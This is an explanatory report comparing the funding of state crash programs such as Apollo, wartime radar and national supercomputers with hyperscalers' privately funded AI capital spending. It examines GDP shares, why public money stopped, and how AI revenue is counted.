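# State crash programs and the privately funded AI investment surge: how the funding differs and what that means for how long it lasts

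## Crash programs and the AI investment surge: definitions and sizes

A crash program is a government effort that raises spending on one technology very quickly to reach a set goal by a deadline. The standard examples are the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, and, in peacetime, the Apollo program, which landed astronauts on the Moon in 1969. Wartime radar and some national supercomputer projects were also crash programs. Public money paid for all of them. In the United States, this money comes from appropriations, which Congress grants for a stated purpose and usually has to renew each year.

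The AI surge is the rapid rise since 2023 in spending on AI chips, data centers and the power to run them. Private companies do most of this spending, with money from customers, the profits of older businesses, lenders and shareholders. No legislature votes on the total, and the spending has no agreed end point.

People still compare the AI surge to state crash programs. In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) assumed that such a program would have three features: the government starts it, it combines private computing resources, and its spending reaches about the same share of the economy as the Manhattan Project or Apollo did at its peak. The AI surge has spending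 on that scale, but companies started it, and they compete for chips instead of pooling them.

### Why the comparison matters for forecasts

Many forecasts of AI capability extrapolate from a period when computing budgets were growing fast. Developers train a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) by running enormous numbers of arithmetic operations on specialized chips, and larger training runs have generally produced better models. Improved algorithms have also contributed to this progress.

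Over a long period, rapid growth in the computation used to train the largest AI models depends mostly on higher spending. Epoch AI's researchers have studied whether the computation in the largest training runs can keep growing fourfold a year until the end of the decade. Berg and Ho assume that price-performance, the amount of computation a dollar of hardware buys, improves by about 30% a year. That leaves a factor of about three (4 ÷ 1.3) that developers have to find every year by spending more, training for longer, or putting a larger share of their chips to work on one model. The last two options are limited, because a run that takes years will finish with outdated methods and the share of chips cannot go above 100%.

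The same paper estimates that a budget on Apollo's scale could fund a training run of about 1.2 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations. That is several thousand times the size of the run behind GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, and it would come about two years earlier than the existing trend implies. The estimate assumes spending of $244 billion a year for three years, with a fifth going to costs other than hardware, and that computation per dollar rises 30% a year. It also assumes that the chips run for 100 days at 40% of their rated speed, using lower-precision arithmetic that doubles the rated speed.

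Apollo also shows the danger of extending such a trend. The first American flew in space in 1961, and two astronauts walked on the Moon eight years later. Anyone extending that trend in 1969 would have expected lunar bases within about a decade. The last crew left the Moon in December 1972, and nobody landed there in the next fifty years. The funding had sped up progress, and the faster progress lasted about as long as the funding did. It is uncertain whether AI would follow the same course, but a forecaster who extends an AI trend is also forecasting its funding, often without saying so.

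### The companies and their cash

*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) divides the AI industry into hardware vendors such as the chip designer Nvidia, cloud companies that own data centers and rent out computing, and laboratories that train models. The groups overlap, since Google belongs to all three.

Hyperscalers are the largest cloud and data center companies: Amazon, Alphabet (the parent of Google), Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. Carpinelli and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for the cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which together hold 65% of the world cloud market. They note that Meta sometimes counts as a "quasi-hyperscaler" because its data centers worldwide are on a comparable scale, although they mainly serve its own applications. A model developer is a company that trains frontier AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic.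 It sells chatbot subscriptions or charges other businesses by the amount of text its models process, and it often rents its computing from hyperscalers. Part of what a chatbot subscriber pays therefore passes from the model developer to a hyperscaler, and then to Nvidia for chips. But the hyperscaler has to buy the chips before it collects any rent.

Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment. According to company remarks reproduced in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), about 65% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 went on servers and networking equipment, which have useful lives of about six years. The rest went on data centers, which last seven to 40 years.

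Operating cash flow is the cash a company's business brings in before it pays for investment. Free cash flow is what remains after capex. Amazon (2026) reported operating cash flow of $168.3 billion for the twelve months to September 2026, up 29% on the year before. Its capex (spending on property and equipment, net of sales and incentives) grew faster, from about $116 billion to about $211 billion, so free cash flow fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion.

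A company with negative free cash flow must use its savings or raise outside capital by borrowing or selling shares. Alphabet, like Amazon, now has negative free cash flow. Gerut (2026), in *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*, reported third-quarter capex of $51.4 billion and free cash flow of minus $9.1 billion. As of October 2026, the combined twelve-month free cash flow of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta was still positive, at about $62 billion by Fitzgerald's count, down from $209 billion a year before.

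### Sizes on one basis

A common way to compare spending across eighty years is to express it as a share of each year's gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in that year. Berg and Ho put the Manhattan Project at 0.4% of US GDP in its peak year and NASA at about 0.8% at the height of Apollo. The fullest series for the AI surge is in Wachter and Wachter's *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (2026), which adds up the capex of the five hyperscalers from company filings and the companies' own forecasts.

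| Effort | Year | Spending | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | peak | $122 billion, scaled to the 2025 economy | 0.4% |
| NASA | peak | $244 billion, scaled to the 2025 economy | 0.8% |
| Five hyperscalers | 2022 | $155 billion | 0.6% |
| Five hyperscalers | 2024 | $226 billion | 0.8% |
| Five hyperscalers | 2025 | $381 billion | 1.2% |
| Five hyperscalers | 2026 (forecast) | $755 billion | 2.4% |
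| Five hyperscalers | 2027 (estimate) | $1,090 billion | 3.4% |

On this basis, the five companies matched NASA's peak in 2024 and reach three times that peak in 2026, or six times the Manhattan Project's. Their spending was flat from 2022 to 2023, then rose 51% in 2024, 69% in 2025 and a forecast 98% in 2026. The 2027 figure is much less certain than the others because no company had issued formal guidance for that year, so Wachter and Wachter estimated it from contracts, lease commitments and capacity targets.

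Companies raised their spending plans during 2026. In February, Fortune (2026) reported a forecast of about $646 billion for hyperscalers' capex that year, or 2% of GDP. By late October, Fitzgerald's tally of guidance from just four companies, excluding Oracle, was between $720 billion and $740 billion.

| Company | 2025 capex | 2026 forecast, as of June | 2026 guidance, October |
|---|---|---|---|
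| Amazon | $132 billion | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $91 billion | $180 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $65 billion | $175 billion | $170 billion |
| Meta | $72 billion | $135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Oracle | $21 billion | $65 billion | not in the tally |

The June forecasts for the four companies in both columns add up to $690 billion. With Oracle's $65 billion included, the October guidance for the five companies totals roughly $800 billion, or about 2.5% of GDP. The October total was slightly below July's because Microsoft cut its figure by $5 billion when outside suppliers delivered capacity late, so the drop is weak evidence about Microsoft's willingness to spend. Amazon told investors it expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, Alphabet expects a significant increase, and Fitzgerald thinks a combined trillion dollars from the four is likely.

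### Why published figures disagree

The 2.4% figure is hyperscalers' worldwide capex divided by US GDP. Epoch AI uses a US share of about 70% for that capex. Applying that share lowers the 2026 forecast to about 1.7% of US GDP.

Not all of the money goes to AI, either. Amazon's $220 billion includes robots and satellites (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*), and hyperscalers were already building warehouses, offices and ordinary cloud capacity before the surge. A crude correction is to subtract the whole 2022 total of $155 billion as the older baseline. This leaves $600 billion for 2026, and 70% of that is $420 billion, or about 1.3% of GDP. This subtracts too much because some of the 2022 money already went to AI, and too little because the companies' other spending has probably grown since. Epoch AI's more careful method starts from US statistics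 instead of company accounts. It adds together spending on computers above the 2015–2022 trend, data center construction, and an estimate for networking equipment.

The five-company total would be higher if it included xAI and four smaller firms that rent out AI computing (CoreWeave, Crusoe, IREN and Lambda), which together spent about $38 billion in 2025. The companies also count equipment differently. Microsoft's figures include some leased equipment that Amazon's leave out, and Oracle's exclude chips that its customers supply. Microsoft's accounting year ends in June and Oracle's in May, so "2025" does not cover the same twelve months for every company. Such choices lead to small differences between estimates. D'Innocenzio gives Amazon's 2025 capex as $128 billion, while Wachter and Wachter give $132 billion. In *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast* (2026), Torsten Slok, chief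 economist at the asset manager Apollo, puts hyperscalers' 2025 capex at 1.4% of GDP instead of 1.2%.

Estimates of how much AI spending adds to US growth are lower still, because the United States imports much of the hardware and Carpinelli and colleagues subtract those imports. This is a sound way to measure growth, but it is less useful for a comparison with Apollo, which concerns how much money funders must provide each year, wherever the chips come from.

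The 0.8% figure covers all of NASA, which also paid for scientific satellites and aircraft research in the 1960s, so Apollo alone took a smaller share. Comparing total costs instead of peak years creates a larger distortion. TechRadar, citing Reuters, compares nearly $1.6 trillion of AI investment since 2013 with about $36 billion for the Manhattan Project and $250–300 billion for Apollo, all in today's prices. By that measure AI is more than forty times the size of the Manhattan Project, compared with six times by share of GDP. The totals cover very different lengths of time, and adjusting for inflation doesn't account for economic growth. The Manhattan Project's peak-year spending, scaled to today's economy, is $122 billion, more than three times the inflation-adjusted cost of the entire project.

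The economics newsletter Apricitas describes the AI boom as "vastly exceeding" both projects as a share of the economy. This is true of the Manhattan Project even after the crude corrections, with AI at 1.3% and the Manhattan Project at 0.4%. But AI's corrected share is only about one and a half times NASA's, which is not a vast difference. The AI surge is therefore at least as big as the largest peacetime crash program, and how much bigger depends on what one counts.

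### Three meanings of "durable"

Someone who calls the AI surge durable could mean any of three things, and they can come apart.

- Spending is durable in level if it stays about where it is, year after year.
- It is durable in growth if it keeps rising at its recent rate.
- Progress is durable if the technology goes on improving after spending falls.

Progress can continue after the spending ends. Servers that a company has already bought run for about six years, and researchers keep what they have learned. After a program loses its budget, its technology could keep improving for decades or stop improving.

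The level of spending and its growth are easy to confuse. Suppose an industry spends $100 billion on computing hardware in one year, doubles its spending in each of the next two years, and then holds it at $400 billion. Suppose also that the computing power a dollar buys grows by 30% a year.

| Year | Spending | Computation it buys (year 1 = 1) | Computation if spending had kept doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
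| 1 | $100 billion | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | $200 billion | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 3 | $400 billion | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| 4 | $400 billion | 8.8 | 17.6 |
| 5 | $400 billion | 11.4 | 45.7 |

Spending in this example is durable in level because it never falls, and the industry buys more computation every year. But from year 4 the amount of computation bought grows by 30% a year instead of 160%, because hardware improvement is the only remaining source of growth. Extending the trend of the first three years would give a forecast for year 5 four times higher than what the industry actually buys.

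Financial analysts expect something close to this. Slok reports a consensus forecast that hyperscalers' capex will be roughly 3% of GDP in each year from 2027 to 2029, which is higher than in 2026 and nearly four times NASA's peak share. Capex is roughly doubling in 2026, but at a constant share of GDP it would grow only as fast as the economy, which Wachter and Wachter assume grows about 3% a year in nominal terms.

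## How Apollo, wartime radar and national supercomputers were funded, and why the money stopped

Public funding for a crash program usually runs in a cycle that starts with a goal, set in response to a threat or a national ambition. The national government pays the whole cost, and the legislature votes the money a year at a time. Spending climbs to a peak while the program buys its equipment, then falls or levels off.

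A common explanation for why the money stopped, that politicians chose to stop paying, is incomplete. It is true in a weak sense, because every public budget is a political choice. But Apollo's budget fell by almost a third before the Moon landing, while Congress was still granting nearly all the money requested for the program. The US military knew in advance that the wartime research agency behind radar would close when the war ended. Governments have mostly kept paying for supercomputers.

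### From threat to goal

NASA planned a Moon landing well before it had the money for one. Its long-range plan of December 1959 put a crewed landing some time after 1970, and by mid-1960 it had named the spacecraft Apollo. According to Logsdon's *Project Apollo*, a panel of President Eisenhower's science advisers estimated in December 1960 that Apollo would cost $8 billion and that landing people on the Moon would take a further $26 billion to $38 billion. Eisenhower replied that he "was not about to hock his jewels", and his last budget included no money for Apollo. John F. Kennedy succeeded him in January 1961. When NASA's leaders asked Kennedy on March 22 to restore the Apollo money, he put off the decision but approved another $114 million for rockets.

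Three weeks later, on April 12, the Soviet Union put Yuri Gagarin into orbit. At a meeting on April 14, Hugh Dryden, NASA's deputy administrator, told Kennedy that catching up might take a crash program like the Manhattan Project and as much as $40 billion. CIA-trained Cuban exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs on April 17 and failed to start an uprising, which made the United States look weak. Kennedy wrote to Vice President Lyndon Johnson on April 20 to ask which space project gave the country a chance of beating the Soviets, and he announced the Moon goal on May 25.

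The engineering case was much the same in May as in March. A NASA working group had reported in February that a landing needed no new invention and would cost $7 billion. Estimates ranged from that figure to $46 billion. Kennedy mainly wanted to know whether the project would beat the Soviet Union, while a private investor would have wanted a narrower range and to know who would buy trips to the Moon afterwards.

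### Yearly votes and an early peak

After the announcement, NASA had to request funding every year. For fiscal 1967, which ran from July 1966 to June 1967, it requested $5.58 billion, according to Apollo Explorer's *Chariots for Apollo*. President Johnson cut the request to $5.012 billion, and Congress cut it further to $4.968 billion. So $568 million of the $612 million in cuts came from the White House, where the Bureau of the Budget weighed NASA's plans against those of every other department.

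NASA's appropriations peaked in fiscal 1965, which ended four years before Apollo 11 landed, according to Apollo Explorer's *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, a history of the lunar missions. Appropriations fell in each of the next two fiscal years.

| Fiscal year | NASA appropriation | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | $5.25 billion | Peak |
| 1966 | $5.18 billion | Johnson's budget director first advises delaying the landing |
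| 1967 | $4.97 billion | White House and Congress cut NASA's request by $612 million |
| 1968 | about $4.6 billion | Congress cuts the request by $517 million |
| 1969 | under $4 billion | Last full year before the landing |
| 1970 | under $4 billion | Apollo 11 lands in July 1969 |
| 1971 | $3.3 billion | NASA drops Apollo 18, 19 and 20 |

An appropriation allows an agency to sign contracts, but much of the cash goes out later, as contractors do the work. NASA's spending therefore peaked in fiscal 1966, after its appropriations had. In a 1999 interview that appears in The Space Review's *Astronauts, guns, and butter*, Charles Schultze, Johnson's budget director from 1965 to 1968, put fiscal 1966 spending at about $6 billion. By his figures, a little over $4 billion went to the Moon landing, just under $2 billion to science, aircraft and new technology, and $14 million to work on what would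 come after the Moon.

### The budget director, the war and the tax increase

Schultze twice advised Johnson to delay the Moon landing. In early 1966 he proposed putting it off until the 1970s and canceling the projects planned to follow Apollo, together the second-largest saving on a list of possible cuts. The civilian space program then cost over $5 billion a year, against $1.8 billion for the "war on poverty", but Johnson refused the proposal.

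Schultze tried again in August 1967, seven months after a fire on the launch pad had killed three astronauts. He thought NASA would probably miss its deadline anyway, and wrote that it was better to drop the goal at once "in the name of competing national priorities" than to give it up a year later because of technical problems. Johnson kept the goal but reluctantly accepted some cuts to Apollo's budget. In the interview, Schultze objected to the suggestion that he had wanted to put Apollo on hold. He said he had been looking to cut a couple of hundred million dollars from a program of three to four billion, and was willing to let the landing come a year or two late.

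The pressure came mainly from the Vietnam War. Schultze's best guess was that by about 1969 or 1970 the war was adding $20–25 billion a year to federal spending, three or four times the cost of the space program. Johnson put off asking for a tax increase to pay for it because he expected Congress to demand cuts in return to his Great Society programs, which included the beginnings of Medicare and Medicaid. Schultze suspected that Johnson also feared losing control of the war if he had to make a patriotic case for the tax.

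Johnson asked for the tax in 1967, and Congress demanded cuts. The administration agreed to find about $2.5 billion, and Schultze recalled proposing that about $350 million of it come from space. The space program would have supplied 14% of the savings, though it received only 3–5% of federal spending. Schultze described this as only a little more than the program's share of the spending the government could cut, presumably because the war and Social Security were hard to reduce. When Johnson signed NASA's authorization bill that August, he said he would not oppose Congress's reductions because the federal deficit might reach $29 billion instead of the $8.1 billion forecast early in the year.

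So far this fits the usual explanation that a war and new social programs took Apollo's money, but that explanation doesn't account for which parts of NASA lost funding.

### Apollo shrank because its equipment was built

Schultze also said in the interview that spending on the landing had peaked by the time of the budget fights, because NASA's contractors had already received the orders for the big equipment and built it. He was speaking from memory after thirty years and had an interest in playing down his own cuts, so his claim is worth checking against the budgets of the time.

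The budgets largely support him. According to Apollo Explorer's *Moonport*, a history of the launch facilities, Apollo's research and development funding fell from $2.9 billion in fiscal 1967 to $2 billion in fiscal 1969. The decline came mostly from the administration, which asked for less each year. Congress cut only about $50 million from the Apollo request for fiscal 1968 and $14 million from the next one.

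Some of the smaller requests must reflect pressure from the Bureau of the Budget, and Schultze, its director, admitted that the budget figures alone cannot separate the president's decisions from the natural course of the program. But he also recalled that in the year after his 1967 memo, Apollo spent less than even the reduced level he had proposed, because work had slipped and rockets take time to build. NASA still met the deadline, so the program was not short of money.

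The projects planned to follow Apollo fared much worse. The largest was Apollo Applications, which became the Skylab orbiting laboratory. Others were NERVA, a nuclear rocket engine, and Voyager, an uncrewed Mars mission (NASA later reused the name for its probes to the outer planets).

| Program | 1968 request | 1968 received | 1969 request | 1969 received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | $2,546.5 million | $2,496 million | $2,039 million | $2,025 million |
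| Apollo Applications | $454.7 million | $253 million | $439.6 million | $150 million |

Congress cut the request for Apollo by 2% in the first year and by less than 1% in the second. It cut the request for Apollo Applications by 44% and then 66%, though James Webb, NASA's administrator, told the Senate that the first Apollo Applications cut was 31%. Congress also eliminated Voyager in fiscal 1968, cut NERVA sharply, and took 22% off the request for space science.

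NASA's appropriation fell by about $1 billion between fiscal 1967 and fiscal 1969, and Apollo's decline accounted for about $0.9 billion of that. For fiscal 1969 the administration requested a total of $519 million for Apollo Applications, NERVA and two new Mars missions. Even if Congress had granted all of it, these projects would have replaced little more than half of what Apollo had lost. NASA needed a large new program to keep its budget level, and nobody in the White House or Congress was willing to start one.

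Apollo had a goal and a date, both of which President Kennedy had set publicly before his assassination. Schultze said that reaching the Moon was "in concrete" and that reaching it in the 1960s was at least in "soft concrete". Apollo's successors had no date, and no rival was close to achieving them first. They also had no paying customers to take over the funding when Congress lost interest. By 1966, after the successful two-man Gemini flights, many Americans believed that the country had already won the space race. *Moonport* names improved relations with the Soviet Union as probably the biggest reason for Apollo's decline. That seems right for the 1970s, but the Soviet threat had become much less pressing well before the landing, and Congress still funded Apollo almost in full.

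### Nixon and the canceled flights

Apollo lost its protection once it had met its goal. Just before the first landing, NASA had scheduled nine more flights, Apollo 12 to Apollo 20. In September 1969 a group that included Vice President Spiro Agnew and NASA's administrator, Thomas Paine, proposed several plans for what should follow. The most ambitious called for a station in lunar orbit by 1978, a base on the Moon and a 50-person station around the Earth by 1980, and people on Mars from 1983. It would have raised NASA's budget to $8 billion a year by 1976. Even the least ambitious plan needed slightly more than $4 billion a year, but NASA got $3.3 billion for fiscal 1971.

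Apollo's budget fell by nearly half and dropped below $1 billion for the first time in eight years. *Moonport* describes much of this decline as an expected slowdown in costs, but the rest forced NASA to cancel missions. It had cut Apollo 20 by March 1970, and it cut Apollo 18 and 19 that September. Kennedy Space Center and its contractors laid off thousands of people.

*How Richard Nixon Changed NASA* (Callahan, 2014) reports a talk in which the space historian John Logsdon divided responsibility for the lost Apollo flights between President Nixon, who often gets the blame, and NASA itself. Nixon's budget for fiscal 1971 cut NASA by 10%, but NASA chose to cancel the last two flights to free money for the space shuttle. Its administrator, Thomas Paine, also agreed to give up the Saturn V, the rocket that had carried the crews to the Moon. After the near-disaster of Apollo 13, Nixon proposed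 canceling Apollo 16 and 17 because he feared an accident before the 1972 election, but both flew.

Nixon's larger decision was not to set another goal that would need an investment comparable to Apollo's. In March 1970 he said that space spending had to take its place "within a rigorous system of national priorities". Logsdon thinks one can call the decision a major mistake or defend it as a fair reading of what the public wanted. Tom Whitehead, a Nixon assistant, remarked that no one, including NASA, had ever given the White House a compelling reason to push space.

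Political choice is therefore a strong explanation for why some projects never began and why three of the nine remaining flights were cancelled. It is a much weaker explanation for the decline in spending before 1969, when NASA was finishing its planned purchases.

### Radar: an agency that was due to close

The wartime radar effort grew faster than Apollo and stopped more abruptly. In June 1940, after the German breakthrough in France, the engineer and science administrator Vannevar Bush brought President Roosevelt a one-page proposal for a committee to organize research on new weapons. Roosevelt approved the committee and at first paid for it from his discretionary funds. A year later he made it part of a larger agency, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which Congress funded through appropriations.

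*The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) gives the early budgets of the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) as $6.2 million in 1940–41, $39.6 million in 1941–42 and $142.5 million in 1942–43, a 23-fold increase in two years. By mid-1946 OSRD had spent over $536 million, more than $9 billion in 2022 prices, through some 2,500 contracts. It had only about 1,500 staff at its peak because it contracted the research out to universities and companies.

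OSRD's contracts put little financial risk on the people doing the work. Each ran for a short period, such as six months, with an informal understanding that OSRD would extend it if the work went well. Contractors usually started work on a letter of intent, weeks or months before signing. OSRD reimbursed their costs, including overheads, and paid for research on a problem instead of a finished device. It chose contractors for speed and quality over price, and where the science was uncertain it paid rival teams to try different approaches. Companies did care about later profits, and several refused to sign until the committee dropped a clause that let the government decide who would own their inventions. Most corporate contracts then gave the company the first right to patent. But no company had to find a buyer for the research before starting it.

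The Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) was the center of radar research. It opened in the autumn of 1940 with an initial contract of $455,000 and had about 30 physicists by mid-December. At its peak in 1945, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, it employed 3,500 people and spent close to $4 million a month, though other counts put the staff at around 4,000. Government contracts with the laboratory totaled about $107 million over the whole war, while industry built some $1.5 billion of radar equipment to its designs, so research was a small part of what the government spent on radar.

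The laboratory closed on December 31, 1945, four and a half months after Japan's surrender. This did not require anyone in Washington to turn against radar, because OSRD was set to end automatically with the war. The National Academy of Sciences' *The Postwar Organization of Science* shows that the War and Navy Departments knew this. In April 1944, they held a conference on how to keep leading scientists in military research after the war.

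Politics did interfere with the replacement, as with Apollo's successor. The two departments asked the Academy, a private body that advises the government, to set up a Research Board for National Security, and by February 1945 the board had members and a work plan. Harold Smith, Roosevelt's budget director, objected that the board would not answer to any part of the government. On March 31 Roosevelt barred the departments from funding it.

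The military then took over the funding directly. Stratton and Hill (1946), who ran MIT's new Research Laboratory of Electronics, describe the handover there in *Final Report*. Shortly after the Japanese surrender, following a request from President Truman, OSRD's radar division set aside enough money to continue basic research at roughly a peacetime rate until June 30, 1946. The Army Signal Corps, the Army Air Forces and the Navy's Office of Research and Inventions then shared the cost equally. The laboratory had about 80 research staff and some 60 others.

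The Research Laboratory of Electronics, the wartime laboratory's successor, was far smaller. An encyclopedia entry, *Research Laboratory of Electronics*, gives its annual budget as $600,000 from the military and $50,000 from MIT. The wartime laboratory's peak spending of $4 million a month equals $48 million a year, so the successor ran on little more than 1% of that rate. But the joint military program that funded it was still supporting research at MIT fifty years later, according to MIT News' *Lab's funding stemmed from postwar government contract* (1996).

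Military research as a whole did not shrink in this way. As OSRD wound down, Time magazine reported that the Army and Navy were prepared to spend $135–175 million a year on research, much of it at universities. Before the war, all university research in the country had totaled about $30 million a year, and OSRD's whole budget in 1942–43 had been $142.5 million. The Army and Navy plans covered nuclear physics, medicine, astronomy and much else, so they are weak evidence about radar funding. They do suggest that the armed services had come to value research and kept funding it after the emergency, across a wider range of work. OSRD formally existed until *Terminating the Office of Scientific Research and Development* (Truman, 1947) ended it as of December 31, 1947 and passed its remaining affairs to the military. Large-scale radar research returned to MIT in the early 1950s, when air defense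 became urgent and the military set up Lincoln Laboratory.

### Supercomputers: renewed one machine at a time

Of these programs, national supercomputers are the most similar to AI in what the money buys, which is mostly chips, buildings and power. A government typically funds one very large machine, uses it for several years and then decides whether to fund another. Each machine can be a small crash program with its own speed target and deadline.

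Japan's K computer nearly lost its funding halfway through the project. It was planned as the world's fastest computer, capable of 10 quadrillion operations a second, when the fastest existing machine reached 1.75 quadrillion. insideHPC's *Budget set for Japan's next generation super in 09* (2009) gives the total budget as ¥115 billion (about $1.3 billion) for fiscal years 2006 to 2012, including ¥19 billion for fiscal 2009.

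The Democratic Party of Japan won power in August 2009 after promising free high school education and monthly child allowances, and it needed savings to pay for them. A new panel, the Government Revitalization Unit, reviewed several hundred programs at public hearings. When it reached the supercomputer in November, the government had spent ¥54.5 billion on the project and the science ministry wanted about ¥27 billion for the next year. According to International Business Times' *Japan's freeze on supercomputers marks end of era*, one panel member asked whether Japan needed to be number one. The panel recommended cutting nearly all of the ministry's request. Computerwoche's *Japan may put brakes on fastest supercomputer project* reported that the decision took about an hour.

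Nobel laureates, university presidents and academic societies protested at once, holding press conferences and lobbying the prime minister. Within a month, the science ministry received more than 150,000 e-mails about the proposed science cuts. On December 16 the finance minister and other cabinet members agreed to give the project up to ¥22.78 billion if the ministry cut another ¥5 billion from its requests, according to The Japan Times' *Supercomputer back in budget loop* (2009). That was about 15% less than the ministry had wanted and 20% more than the project had received the year before. Physics Today's *Cuts to science budget moderated in Japan* (2010) reported that the completion date moved back seven months, to June 2012.

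At the same cabinet meeting, ministers scrapped the GX rocket, which the government was developing with private companies to win commercial satellite launches, because its business prospects were poor. It needed a further ¥94 billion of public money, and each launch would have cost about ¥8 billion, too much to attract foreign customers. Nobody judged the supercomputer on its business prospects, and its supporters defended it on grounds of science and national standing. These are only two projects, but they illustrate how a public program can be safer when nobody expects it to make money.

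The K computer became the fastest in the world in June 2011 and ran until August 2019. By then Japan had paid for a successor, Fugaku, which took first place in June 2020. Private companies' involvement was less steady. Two of Japan's three large supercomputer makers, NEC and Hitachi, had withdrawn for lack of public funds by the time of the 2009 hearing, leaving only Fujitsu to build the K computer with the state research institute Riken.

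The United States has also built supercomputers one generation after another. Between 2016 and 2024 the Department of Energy spent about $1.8 billion on the Exascale Computing Project, which developed software and hardware technology for computers that perform a billion billion operations a second. The department bought the machines, Frontier, Aurora and El Capitan, under separate contracts for three national laboratories, and Congress could have stopped the funding after any of them.

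Public machines lost their lead anyway, because companies began to buy far more. Epoch AI estimates that companies owned about 40% of the computing power in the world's AI supercomputers in 2019 and about 80% in 2025, while the share held by governments and universities fell below 20%. The estimate comes from a sample of about 500 machines that covers only 10–20% of the world total, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the change is too large for sampling error to explain. Governments could fall far behind without cutting their budgets, because companies were doubling theirs. The K computer's entire seven-year budget of $1.3 billion equals about 15 hours of spending at the rate forecast for the five hyperscalers in 2026.

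### What stopped the money, and what had protected it

Public money stopped or levelled off for three reasons, which gave different amounts of warning. Apollo's spending fell because NASA had bought most of what it needed. Anyone with access to its contracts could have predicted the decline years ahead, though not that Congress would refuse to fund a large successor. The Radiation Laboratory closed because the war ended, which its staff knew would happen but could not date. Supercomputer budgets stayed modest because each new machine had to compete with other public spending, such as schools and child allowances in Japan. This competition can limit funding in any annual budget, and is more likely to do so after a change of government.

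Only the first of these depends on a program having a finite list of things to buy, and the AI surge has no such list. Companies must keep replacing their servers to maintain their computing capacity, and no single data center completes the task as the last Saturn V did. This removes one reason for spending to fall, but it also means that funders must continue to agree to pay.

Not having to earn a return helped protect the programs' funding while it lasted. Schultze always doubted that sending people to the Moon was worth the cost, and the most he would say for it in 1999 was that, as "an entertainment tax", it had not been bad value per head. A company's finance director with the same doubts would have looked for sales to justify the next year's budget. NASA needed votes instead, and space contracts helped it get them, because many members of Congress who might have preferred to spend the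 money on cities came from states with those contracts.

The second protection was that the programs had no lenders of their own. The US government borrowed heavily in the late 1960s, but the Treasury would repay its bondholders out of general revenue whether or not anyone reached the Moon. Schultze could therefore treat a delay of a year or two as a saving. Riken could likewise manage the K computer's seven-month delay because it had no construction loan to service. A company that borrows to build a data center owes interest during any delay, and its chips lose value before they bring in any revenue.

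## What customers pay for AI, and how much revenue the spending needs

Hyperscalers have to recover their spending from customers, which NASA did not have to do for Apollo. Under ordinary assumptions, a year's capital spending must bring in about a quarter of its cost in revenue every year, plus enough to cover electricity and staff. Cloud revenue has grown fast enough to justify what the large cloud companies spent in 2025. To justify what they are spending in 2026, it has to grow by roughly another half. A good part of the revenue they have under contract depends on a few model developers.

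### Where a customer's dollar goes

Suppose a business pays $100 to use Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models. It probably pays by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word, so its bill rises with use. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that business customers who pay this way supplied about 80% of Anthropic's $16.3 billion revenue in the first half of 2026. In the same period, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on running its models for customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for developing future ones. At those proportions, about $15 of the $100 goes to running the models and about $60 to developing their successors. Anthropic relies on other companies for most of its computing, so much of that $75 goes to cloud companies, which spend part of it on chips.

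Each company records its own revenue. If hyperscalers received the whole $75 and spent $40 of it on chips, the three companies' revenues would add up to $215, though the customer paid only $100. Each company's figure is correct, but adding up "AI revenue" across the industry overstates what users are willing to pay.

Some double counting happens within a single sale. Many customers buy Claude through cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft or Google. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains that Anthropic records the customer's full bill as revenue, then lists the cloud company's share as a sales and marketing cost. Market totals may have a similar problem. The research firm Synergy now ranks Anthropic among the ten largest sellers of cloud infrastructure services, according to Haranas's *Cloud Market Share Q3* (2026). Anthropic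 is also one of the largest buyers, so Synergy's total can include the same dollar twice unless the firm removes the overlap.

### Revenue that starts with an investor

A model developer can also pay its cloud bill with money from investors, and some of those investors are also its suppliers. Fortune (2026) lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia among Anthropic's backers. According to Catenaa, Alphabet has pledged up to $40 billion, depending on whether Anthropic meets performance milestones. If Anthropic spends some of that on Google's cloud, Google will record money from its parent company as revenue.

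Microsoft is also both an investor in OpenAI and its largest computing supplier. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, examines an income statement showing that OpenAI paid Microsoft close to half of its $34 billion in costs, including about 81% of the costs of serving customers. Nvidia likewise invests in the data center company CoreWeave and is its most important supplier, according to The Information's *Anthropic Blindsides Its Business Partners*. Wachter and Wachter found that the equipment CoreWeave obtained on credit from manufacturers, chiefly Nvidia, grew 12.5-fold in 2025.

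Anthropic's customers now pay for most of its operating expenses, which makes circular deals of this kind less worrying in its case. In the third quarter of 2026, it had revenue of $17.0 billion and operating expenses of $17.5 billion, including a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. Revenue therefore covered all its other operating expenses, so investors' money passing through Anthropic cannot explain most of the rent it pays today. The comparison leaves out whatever Anthropic spends on building its own data centers, and the company still needs investors to make its long-term promises believable.

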